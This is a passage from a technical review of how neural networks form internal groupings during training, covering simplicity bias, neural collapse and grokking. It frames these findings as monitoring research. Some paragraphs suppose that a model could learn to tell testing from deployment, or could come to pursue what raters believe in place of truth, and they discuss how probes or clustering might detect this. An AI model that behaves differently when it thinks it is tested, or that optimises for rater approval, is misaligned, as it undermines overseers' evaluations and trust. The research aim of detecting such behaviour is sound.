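A network can also learn a task without forming a new grouping in its hidden layer. This happens in the lazy regime, where the hidden activations stay close to their random starting values and very small weight changes are enough to produce the right answers. In the rich regime, the hidden activations change substantially and come to reflect the task.

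Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied both regimes on a task that seems to need an abstract idea. The network receives two symbols, each a random list of d numbers, and must classify them as the same or different. It trains on a fixed set of symbols and is then tested on new ones. The regime depends on a constant that divides the network's output, with the learning rate adjusted to match. When the constant is tiny, a very small change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the hidden layer barely has to change.

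Four hidden units are enough to solve the task. When each symbol is a single number, their combined output is

f = |z₁ + z₂| − ρ |z₁ − z₂|

where z₁ and z₂ are the symbols, ρ is a large number and a positive output means "same". With ρ = 10, the pair (3, 3) gives 6 and the pair (3, 1) gives 4 − 20 = −16. The formula works for numbers the network has never met, although it fails for different numbers that are very close together. Richly trained networks developed weights of this form, with some units adding the two symbols and others subtracting them.

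Such a network needs few examples. Tong and Pehlevan's approximation puts its accuracy on new symbols at about 91% after training on three symbols, 97% after five and over 99.9% after ten, regardless of symbol length. A lazy network can also learn the task, but it relies on statistical differences between same and different pairs. The number of training symbols it needs can grow as fast as the square of the symbols' length, so doubling the length could quadruple the number. Rich training also helped with images of random patterns and of rotated shapes. With photographs from unfamiliar classes, richer networks generally did better, but the richest did worst, possibly because it overfitted.

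The regime therefore affects whether the hidden activations change enough to be worth tracking. In a lazy network, they hardly change even as the behaviour does, so a probe on them would give nearly the same result at the first checkpoint as at the last. In a rich network, the hidden activations come to group pairs into same and different. Tong and Pehlevan examined this grouping in finished networks, so their results don't show whether it forms before the network starts to answer correctly.

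### When one feature is enough

In the experiments described so far, networks learned complex distinctions late. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data on which networks never seem to learn them. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A simple feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, while for a complex feature the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the number line. Each feature could predict the label perfectly by itself.

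Shuffling a feature, or a group of features, across the test examples breaks its link with the label, which shows whether a trained network relied on it. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features together changed neither the networks' answers nor the distribution of the scores behind them, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was absent.

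Shah and colleagues found the same with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly but ignored the photographs. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The preference persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was ambiguous for a tenth of the examples, so using it alone limited accuracy to 95%, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored 94–95% on new examples, and an extensive search over training settings did not help. They fitted at least 98% of the training examples, presumably by memorising many of the ambiguous ones, which would have removed most of the error that could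 have pushed them towards the complex features.

Results this extreme come from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers chose such data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in data that researchers assemble themselves. Natural features are rarely all perfectly predictive or so cleanly separable. The bias may also depend on the type of network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which researchers could construct noisy datasets that transformers, the design behind current language models, fail to learn because their simplicity bias is so strong.

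More data can overcome the preference if the complex feature predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

Here N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits are needed because the rule's predictions are imperfect. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no extra bits. The better rule has the shorter total length once there are more than (1,100 − 100) / 0.2 = 5,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label and shape was a harder but better one. The features that networks used changed with the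 amount of data in the way the theory predicts.

The same reasoning applies to distinctions that developers would prefer a network not to use. In a second version, each image carried a watermark, a small pattern that helped to reveal which of several sources it came from. To use the watermarks, the network had to memorise many patterns. The theory predicts that a network will ignore the watermark when data are scarce and use it when data are plentiful, provided that knowing the source improves its predictions. A network could likewise start to distinguish testing from deployment once it had enough data, if the distinction helped it to predict what training rewards.

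The order of the examples also matters. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to sort drawings of bugs. One visible feature was enough to classify six of the eight kinds, and the other two were exceptions. When the simple cases came first, the odds of progressing from the rule alone to the rule plus its exceptions were 2.2 times higher than under the other two orders. Networks trained on the same sequences also showed a simplicity bias.

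### Concepts that coincide in training

Under Marty and colleagues' formula, if the simple rule and the complex one predict the training labels equally well, the number of wasted bits per example is the same for both, so no amount of data makes up for the complex rule's extra length. The theory of singular modes suggests something similar, since two properties that always occur together belong to a single mode.

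A model could fail to separate two concepts that bear on its goals if they always coincide during training. Suppose people rate a model's statements and never make a mistake. Then "true" and "what the raters believe" pick out the same statements, and a model that pursues either one gets the same score. Similarly, if a game-playing agent always finds its coin at the right-hand end of the level, "reach the coin" and "go right" call for the same moves. In both cases, training gives the network no reason to separate the two concepts, so they can stay merged. A researcher looking for a boundary between them would then find none.

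A probe fitted to the same data couldn't distinguish "true" from "what the raters believe", even if the network did, because the two concepts would have identical labels. Telling two concepts apart requires inputs on which their labels differ, such as a false statement that the raters accept or, in Shah and colleagues' images, a zero above a truck.

The network already produces some output for such inputs. Shah and colleagues' networks would classify the zero above a truck by its digit, although the digit and the photograph never indicated different classes in training. A network's behaviour on such inputs can therefore be fixed before it has any internal boundary between the concepts. If the boundary forms only later, when training includes them, it appears too late to be used to predict that behaviour.

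The main objection is that a network can encode a feature without using it. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test measures only outputs, so it can't rule out that the networks' middle layers still represented the photograph. They probably did to some extent, because even random weights pass on much of the input. In the earlier experiment with merged labels, a network that gave airplanes and dogs the same label still kept them apart in its last layer. But that network had to recognise both kinds of picture to label them correctly, whereas a network that can recognise the digit doesn't need the photograph.

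There is less evidence about features that a network can do without, but it suggests that training tends to neglect them. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of their data, the weights on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment and found that longer training did not reduce the network's reliance on digits. Its results also hint that training removes some of the information about other features that the random starting weights had passed on.

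Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds with a method designed to make them learn more varied features, and fitted probes for the photograph to the middle layers. The probes recovered the photograph much less well in the early rounds than in the late ones. Networks' neglect of the photograph can therefore be overcome, but doing so took a change to the training method.

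Large language models are more likely to keep such concepts apart, because they learn from varied text before being trained on a narrow task. Truth and popular belief coincide in some documents and conflict in many others. The content of the training data can determine which distinctions a model learns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments by Qin and colleagues in which the mix of sentences determined whether language models learned hierarchical grammar or surface shortcuts. A pretrained model may therefore start fine-tuning with both concepts already encoded. If they coincide in the fine-tuning data, the model's goals can change without a new boundary forming, because its output only has to become dependent on one concept or the other. A probe that shows both concepts are readable would miss that change. Ablation at successive checkpoints, or test inputs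 on which the two concepts differ, would be needed to detect it.

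## Measurements of image classifiers after they fit their training data

If training continues after an image classifier labels every training image correctly, its activations keep changing. The loss also keeps falling, because it depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it falls from 0.51 to 0.01 as that probability rises from 60% to 99%.

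In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured last-layer activations during this late period. They trained three standard image network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data). Across designs and datasets, the activations moved towards the same symmetric arrangement, and kept doing so long after the training error had reached zero. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse.

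### Four linked properties

In the table, h is the last-layer activation of a training image, μ_c is the mean activation of class c, and μ is the average of the C class means. The final layer scores class c as w_c·h + b_c. W is the matrix with rows w_c, and M is the matrix with rows μ_c − μ.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variability collapse | The activations of a class shrink to their mean | h − μ_c → 0 for every h in class c |
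| Simplex arrangement | The class means lie equally far from the centre, with equal and maximal angles between them | ‖μ_c − μ‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ‖ → 0 and cos(μ_c − μ, μ_c′ − μ) → −1/(C − 1) |
| Self-duality | The final layer's weights for a class point in the direction of that class's mean | W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 |
| Nearest class mean | The network chooses the class whose mean is closest | argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖ |

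With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2, so the means are 120 degrees apart and form an equilateral triangle, for instance with vertices at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Four class means form a regular tetrahedron, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. A fully collapsed network therefore places cats as far from dogs as from ships, regardless of how similar the images look.

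The value −1/(C − 1) comes from centring. Vectors measured from their own centre add up to zero. For C vectors of length 1, the squared length of the sum is C + C(C − 1) × (average cosine), so the average cosine must be −1/(C − 1). Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that an average near this value is no evidence of collapse, because any centred points of equal length produce it. Abrahao had relied on such averages in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew the claims. Papyan and colleagues' measurements don't have this problem, since they tracked how far individual pairs of classes deviated from the predicted cosine.

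The last two properties follow from the first two if the final layer is the best one for the activations it receives. To derive the nearest-mean rule, let m_c = μ_c − μ, with h also measured from μ. The squared distance from h to m_c is ‖h‖² − 2h·m_c + ‖m_c‖². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the centred means m_c have equal lengths. The closest mean is therefore the one with the largest h·m_c, and a final layer aligned with the centred means picks the same class.

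Test accuracy changed little as the activations rearranged, rising by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first epoch at zero training error and the last epoch. It fell in three of the 21 combinations, with the largest drop for DenseNet on ImageNet (from 65.0% to 62.4%), so collapse doesn't guarantee better generalisation.

### Why collapse is optimal when activations are free

Most explanations rely on an idealisation called the unconstrained features model. It drops the requirement that a network compute its activations from images, and lets training set the last-layer activation of every example directly. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, describe a version with squared error:

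cost = average of ½‖Wh − y‖² + (λ_H/2) × average of ‖h‖² + (λ_W/2C) × ‖W‖²

Here y is the correct output, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The constants λ_H and λ_W set how strongly the cost penalises large activations and large weights. Ordinary training often includes a similar penalty on weights, called weight decay.

With W fixed, each training example's contribution to the cost depends only on its activation and label, and exactly one activation minimises it. All examples with the same label therefore have the same best activation, which is variability collapse. For example, if two images of one class have activations 1 and 3, moving both to 2 lowers the average squared activation from 5 to 4 and can't raise the average error, because squared error also penalises spread. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews a similar result for cross-entropy, where replacing every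 output in a class with the class's average output never increases the loss.

The class means are symmetric because the labels are. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are classes and the penalties aren't too large, every optimal solution of this model has class means of equal length at right angles to each other. Subtracting their average puts them in the simplex arrangement. With three classes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) become (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and the cosine between any two is −1/2.

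This argument doesn't involve the images, so it predicts the same collapse for meaningless labels. Leaving out the images is also its main weakness. Real networks usually stop short of exact collapse, and Tirer and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a late layer can't arbitrarily rearrange the activations it receives. They add a penalty for moving away from the previous layer's activations and prove that the spread within classes at the optimum is then smaller than in the previous layer, but not zero.

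Later theory also models the images and the rest of the network. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the best possible solutions for these networks are approximately collapsed, and more closely so as depth grows. When the networks are very deep, their optimal last-layer activations are nearly the same as those of the free-activation model. The proof assumes that all classes are equally common and that identical inputs always have the same label. It does not show that training finds the best solution. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) addresses training more directly. It derives variability collapse from a small loss and a small gradient, and shows that training brings its simplified network to points where both are small.

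In practice, networks can approach neural collapse very slowly. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a five-layer network with cross-entropy for 600 epochs. The network labelled every training image correctly from epoch 10, but its ratio of within-class to between-class spread never fell below 0.076. Rupa counts a network of this kind as collapsed when the ratio is below 0.01, and reached that level by switching to squared error after 200 epochs.

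### Groups that follow the images and not the labels

In the merged-label experiment on CIFAR-10, described at the start, the labels alone did not determine the final activations. The activations formed five clumps that matched the merged labels, but each clump still contained two smaller ones.

Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between the activations of each pair of original classes at successive points in training. The activations of merged classes, such as airplanes and dogs, drew together later than those within each original class and never became as close.

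Yang and colleagues clustered the activations under each of the five labels separately to recover the ten original groups. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together, then split each label's activations into two clusters. The classifier fitted to these clusters reached its 93% accuracy on test images, so the finer grouping also holds for new images. But the researchers specified two clusters per label in advance and matched clusters to class names in whichever way scored best. Recovering the groups would be harder without knowing that each label covered two kinds of image.

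Both groupings can be tight at once, as measured by the within-class variability ratio. Suppose that two merged classes have means 10 apart, and that each consists of two small clumps 0.2 apart, with a variance of 0.0001 inside each clump. The variance of a merged class is then about 0.01, and the ratio for the two merged classes is 0.02 / 200 = 0.0001. For the two clumps inside one merged class, the ratio is 0.0002 / 0.08 = 0.0025. Both ratios are close to zero. A researcher who computed only the ratio for the merged classes would conclude that the network no longer distinguished airplanes from dogs, even though the two were still easy to tell apart.

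Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, randomly splitting each of the ten classes in two to make 20 labels. Nothing in a picture of a cat shows which of the two cat labels it carries, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising the training images. The activations first moved towards ten groups, one for each original class. They separated into 20 groups later, once the network had fitted the labels. At the end of training, the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

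When several classes share one training label, how far apart a network keeps them depends on how different their images look. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 natural superclasses of five, using only the superclass labels. Within one superclass of vehicles, the activations for bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When they merged classes at random instead, the original classes stayed much further apart. Architecture also mattered in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where ResNet and DenseNet kept the finer groups but VGG did not. Some learning rates and levels of weight decay preserved these groups better than others.

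This is the main evidence that a finer grouping can survive inside a class that looks fully merged, though it is less clear whether it would survive indefinitely. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) argue in *Structure Before Collapse* that such structure is temporary. They trained small transformers on invented languages in which related inputs have unrelated labels. In the simplest language, each input names a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, and the label is a combination such as "red circle". Nothing in the loss relates "red circle" more closely to "red square" than to "blue star". Early in training, the activations nevertheless reflected how many attributes two inputs shared, in some models almost perfectly. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened, and in the larger models the labels had moved towards equal separation. The larger models also showed the early pattern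 most clearly, so it wasn't caused by a shortage of dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues' groups, like those in the split-label experiment, are broader than the labels. Separating red circles from red squares lowers the loss, so training works against the similarity between them. In the merged-label experiment the groups are finer than the labels, and only the much weaker pull towards a tight clump works against them. These finer groups were still there after 1,000 epochs, but Zhao and colleagues did not test groups finer than the labels. Their result is still a reason to save early checkpoints, because a relation between classes that is obvious at epoch 30 can be faint at epoch 10,000.

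### New images and rare classes

Papyan and colleagues measured the spread within classes on training images. Yang and colleagues cite two papers that disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training set. Hui and colleagues (2022) concluded that it does not, while Galanti and colleagues found that it carries over to test images and to new classes.

Part of this disagreement may be about how strict the standard is. A network that makes mistakes can't be fully collapsed on test images, because the misclassified ones lie near the wrong mean. For example, in a two-class problem, every test image might land exactly on one of the two training means, but with 10% of each class on the wrong one. If the training means are 1 apart, the test means are 0.8 apart and each class has a variance of 0.09. The variability ratio is then 0.18 / 1.28, or about 0.14, even though the images land on only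 two points. So test activations can form distinct groups without coming close to exact collapse.

The difference between training examples and the wider population has practical effects when a network learns several tasks in turn. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained image networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying stored images from earlier ones. With a small stored sample, a linear probe on the network's activations could still tell the old classes apart, but the network's own answers on the old tasks got much worse. Preserving those answers took far larger samples, and the gap between the network and the probe closed completely only when nearly all the old data were replayed.

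Their explanation is that the stored images collapse into tight clumps, which many different boundaries can separate perfectly. Training settles on a boundary that fits the stored images but may cut through the rest of the old class. The network therefore misclassifies images from the old classes even though their grouping is still readable, and a monitor that only checked whether a probe could find those classes would miss the failure.

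Rare classes can merge completely. Fang and colleagues (2021) found this effect, which they called minority collapse, in a free-activation model where half the classes are common and half are rare. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe it as setting in sharply once the rare classes' share of the data falls below a threshold. The rare classes' activations shrink towards the centre, and their final-layer weights converge to the same values. Two classes with identical weights get identical scores for every input, so the output can't distinguish them however different their activations are.

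In the linear theory, rare distinctions are weak modes that a network learns late, or never if the data are noisy. Minority collapse means that two rare situations can share an output even when the free-activation model is trained to its optimum. Balancing the classes in training is a simple remedy if one knows which are rare. When Lanzillotta and colleagues drew old and new classes equally often in each training batch, the symmetric arrangement returned. But this remedy can't be applied to distinctions nobody has thought to label, such as one between two unusual kinds of test.

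### Why next-word prediction does not fit

A language model is also a kind of classifier, whose classes are the possible next tokens. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse, and language modelling breaks all of them:

- The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than its activations have dimensions.
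- The classes should be equally common. In text, a few tokens are very frequent and most are rare.
- Identical inputs should have the same label. In the collection of children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, over half the sequences begin "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of these.
- Training should continue far past zero error. Language models usually see their data only a few times, and ambiguous text makes zero error impossible.

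The models trained on these stories were small, with 3.4 million to 205 million weights. Larger and longer-trained models came closer to collapse in some ways. The spread within each token's class shrank, and the class means became more evenly distributed over a sphere, which is the nearest available substitute for a simplex. But the final layer's weights did not become better aligned with the class means. Models closer to collapse tended to predict new text better, even among models that differed only in random seed.

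Most of the spread within classes remains in larger models. Abrahao divided the variance of activations in 14 language models into three parts, treating all contexts with the same next token as one class. Differences between contexts that share a next token made up 79–91% of the variance in all but one model. Differences between broad categories of token made up 4–12%, and differences between tokens in the same category made up the rest. The exception, GPT-2 XL, had an unusual arrangement of category means. The proportions hardly depended on model size, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. If the spread were unfinished collapse, larger models would be expected to have less of it.

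Abrahao argues instead that the models need this spread to store information about context. Consider two words in the same category, such as "is" and "are". To choose between them, the model must have different activations in different contexts. Abrahao proves a lower limit on the spread:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

D is the variance of the activations over contexts where one of the two words comes next. The average probability of the first word is q, and I is the information the activation gives about which word the model will choose, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). R is the maximum allowed length of the difference between the two words' readout weights. If the words are equally likely on average and the context almost determines the choice, q is 1/2, I is close to 0.69, and D must be at least about 2.8/R². If context makes no difference, I is 0 and the lower bound on D is also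 0.

Abrahao measured 286 word pairs, and all of them satisfied a closely related inequality, which sets a minimum for the variance in the difference between the two words' scores. The variance was typically about 21 times that minimum, so the theorem shows that some spread is necessary but explains little of its size. The proof covers only pairs of words.

Abrahao also tracked these shares through training, using the Pythia checkpoints and ten token categories defined by clustering the final model's activations. The share of variance between categories stayed at about 3% up to step 16, rose severalfold between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps. It then fell to about 6% at some point between steps 4,000 and 32,000, and partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout. OLMo-2, a language model from another developer,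 showed a similar rise, fall and partial recovery. Grouping tokens by part of speech instead of by clustering gave the same pattern. In Zhao and colleagues' invented languages, the early structure faded and did not recover.

The share of the variance that separates nouns from verbs can fall even if the distance between them stays constant or grows, because other differences can grow faster. Researchers who track concepts through checkpoints by their share of the variance could mistake this fall for forgetting. A probe or an ablation would be a better test of whether the model is losing the distinction. Abrahao's shares also show when groupings form, but not when any behaviour that depends on them appears, so they can't be used to measure the time between the two.

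The eight files that Abrahao downloaded as successive checkpoints of Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model turned out to be identical copies of the final checkpoint. The error showed up as a suspiciously flat curve. For OLMo-2, Abrahao compared the weights of all the checkpoints before measuring anything.

### The dispute over a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed another account of late training three years before Papyan and colleagues' paper, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They tracked how much information a layer's activations carry about the input and about the label. In their small networks, both quantities rose during a short fitting phase. The information about the input then fell slowly, in what they called a compression phase. They attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and argued that compression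 is why networks generalise.

Saxe and colleagues (2018) objected in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the phase depended on the type of unit and on how information was measured. The original networks used tanh units, whose outputs flatten out near −1 and 1, and the measurement sorted these outputs into bins. For example, suppose a tanh unit receives four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2. With a weight of 0.5, its outputs are about −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. These fall into four bins if each bin is 0.1 wide, so the output gives 2 bits of information about the input. With a weight of 5, all four outputs are within 0.001 of −1 or 1 and fall into two bins, so the measured information drops to 1 bit even though each input still produces a different output.

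A ReLU unit doesn't flatten out for large inputs, so growing weights don't push its positive outputs together. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in ReLU networks, although these networks also generalised. They did see compression in tanh networks trained on all the data at once, without the randomness of small batches. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks discarded information about that part while they were fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

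Later work has mostly turned from information to geometry. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added noise to the activations so that the information was well defined, and traced the compression they found to activations of the same class clustering together. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) connects the drop in information to neural collapse, which it treats as a geometric form of compression. On this view, classes can tighten late in training, and this tightening can be measured directly. Saxe and colleagues' counterexamples refute the stronger claims that every network goes through a separate compression phase and that this phase makes it generalise.

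### What collapse could tell a monitor

Neural collapse comes too late to warn about the classes in the labels. Rupa's network classified every training image correctly from epoch 10 but had still not collapsed at epoch 600, so any collapse would come at least 590 epochs after the network fit its training data.

Even collapse is hard to predict. Rupa found that the average length of the last-layer activations fell below a characteristic value an average of 75 epochs before collapse, and did so before collapse in all 12 runs that used the strictest criterion. But this length changed together with collapse, and Rupa calls it "not an early-warning signal". The characteristic value is also defined as the length at the moment of collapse and varies with the network and the dataset, so one has to observe collapse in a similar network first to know the value.

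The merged-label experiment suggests that it is more useful to look for a division within a set of inputs that all receive the same answer. Suppose a language model refuses a dangerous request both in tests and in real use. If its activations for these refusals form two clumps, one for each situation, the model has an internal grouping that its behaviour does not yet show. A researcher could find the clumps without labelling any prompts as tests, and then check what the prompts in each clump have in common.

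Finding a split between testing and deployment in a language model would probably be harder than finding the one between airplanes and dogs, for two reasons. The image classifier had to recognise both kinds of picture, whereas a language model can refuse a request without distinguishing tests from deployment. Also, most of the variance in language models comes from ordinary differences between contexts, such as topic and wording. A clustering method would probably find those differences first, and any split between testing and deployment could be a small part of the remaining variance.

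## Small tasks where the internal change comes before the visible one

Some networks fit their training data thousands of steps before they can handle inputs they haven't seen, and researchers have used this delay to look for internal changes that come before performance on new inputs improves. Power and colleagues reported such a delay in 2022 and named it grokking. The best-understood example is modular addition, where researchers know which algorithm the network eventually learns.

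### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, then 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than a full turn. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Every training step used the whole training set. The network quickly learned to answer all the training pairs correctly, but it needed about 10,000 steps to answer all the test pairs correctly.

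The pairs fall into 113 groups by their answer, so (100, 50) and (30, 7) belong together. A network can memorise the answers to its training pairs without any general way of recognising these groups. By the end of training, this network had one. It turned each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represented the angle by its cosine and sine. It then added the angles of the two numbers with the usual identities:

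cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Two pairs with the same answer give the same total angle, apart from full turns, which don't change the cosine or sine. Finally, the network scored each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The network did this with five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would leave very little margin between the correct answer and some wrong answers. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

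Ablation showed that the network depended on these angles. The five cosines and five sines take up ten directions in the activations. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss.

### Measuring the algorithm while it forms

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how well each earlier version of the network used them. They defined two progress measures, numbers that track a mechanism while it forms. The restricted loss is calculated from only the part of the output scores that varies with a + b at the five frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the algorithm improves, even if memorised answers still dominate the full output. The excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs after removing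 the five frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network starts to depend on the algorithm.

| Training steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 (cleanup) | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

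The lead time is about 8,000 steps measured from the start of circuit formation, and shorter measured from the point where the trend is unmistakable. The ordinary training and test losses show no sign of the internal change during this time.

Weight decay seems to drive both later phases. With the settings used here, it removes 0.1% of each weight per step, so a weight that the gradient doesn't maintain loses almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay favours the algorithm because it needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that test loss drops suddenly because the memorised answers add noise to the algorithm's output on new pairs until the algorithm becomes strong enough to compete. With less weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to grok, and without any regularisation they never did.

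Barez and colleagues describe a similar account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. Varma and colleagues used this account to correctly predict that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, which they called ungrokking.

### How much hindsight the measures need

Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network. A researcher watching at step 3,000 would not have known which five of the 56 possible frequencies to track, or even that frequencies mattered. They also tried the Gini coefficient, which needs less hindsight because it is high when the weights are concentrated in any few frequencies. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The total size of the weights fell throughout the plateau, and measuring it requires no knowledge of the algorithm.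 But a researcher can't tell from this decline whether anything is forming or what it is.

Even with the right measure, Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when the test loss will drop. The right measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other kinds of modular arithmetic and found that concentration in a few frequencies is a good guide for addition, but that for multiplication the better guide is whether the weights lean towards sines or cosines.

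The restricted and excluded losses came out of a study of the network's weights, but computing them requires only the network's output scores over many pairs of numbers. The growing algorithm was therefore already present in those scores, as a faint regular pattern that accuracy and average loss did not reveal. This matters for monitoring because anyone who knew which pattern to look for could have found it without examining the network's internals.

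### Do clusters tighten before the network generalises?

Computing the within-class variability ratio requires much less hindsight, since a researcher only needs the correct answers. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tracked it while a two-layer transformer learned modular arithmetic. They trained on half the input pairs for a million steps, with a weight decay of 1, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The ratio, summed over pairs of classes, fell while the network was still only memorising, then dropped sharply as the network began to generalise.

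They compared it with relative flatness, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the last layer's weights. For a single example it is

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × Σ p_c(1 − p_c)

where W contains the last layer's weights, h is the activation and p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Despite the name, a small value means that the loss is flat. It stayed high throughout memorisation and fell only at about the time the network began to generalise. The clusters therefore started to tighten before the visible change, whereas flatness changed with it and gave no useful lead.

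But the early tightening is weak evidence that a network is about to generalise. The free-activation model predicts collapse even for meaningless labels, so a network that only memorises should also show some tightening. Han and colleagues similarly note that a network could collapse its training set perfectly and still send every new input to the wrong cluster.

To test whether networks need tight clusters to generalise, they trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with an objective that rewarded a high variability ratio. This was a different network from the transformer that grokked. The ratio dropped briefly, then rose for the rest of training, yet accuracy on new images was about 78%, matching that of ordinary training.

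This worked only in a narrow range of settings. A reward ten times stronger made training unstable, and one ten times weaker had almost no effect. When Han and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, a common way to improve accuracy, the same reward no longer raised the ratio. Networks trained with these copies reached 94% accuracy, so the experiment does not show that networks can reach the highest accuracy without tight clusters. Even when the reward loosened the clusters, it did not remove the grouping. The network's answer is a linear function of its last-layer activations, so a network that labels 78% of new images correctly must still separate most of them by class.

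Rewarding a sharp loss reduced accuracy on new images. An image network trained this way on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, but its accuracy rose quickly to the normal level when Han and colleagues removed the reward halfway through training. They call this delayed generalisation that resembles grokking, but leave open whether it works the same way.

They also prove that collapse makes the loss flat if training goes on long enough. Once the classes have collapsed, the network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its last-layer weights. This increases ‖W‖², but the uncertainty p_c(1 − p_c) shrinks exponentially. For example, if two collapsed classes have means at distance 1 on either side of the centre, and the last-layer weights equal those means, the measure is 0.42. If the weights grow fivefold, it drops to 0.005. On this view, collapse is one way to get a flat loss, and there may be others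 that don't involve tight clusters.

### A theory that explains the delay by collapse

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, by Sakamoto and Sato, gives collapse a larger role. Its argument starts from the spread of each class over all possible inputs, including those outside the training set. Let v be this variance, and let m be the distance from the class mean to the boundary with another class, with the mean on the correct side. The chance that the network confuses an input from this class with the other class is at most

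v / (v + m²)

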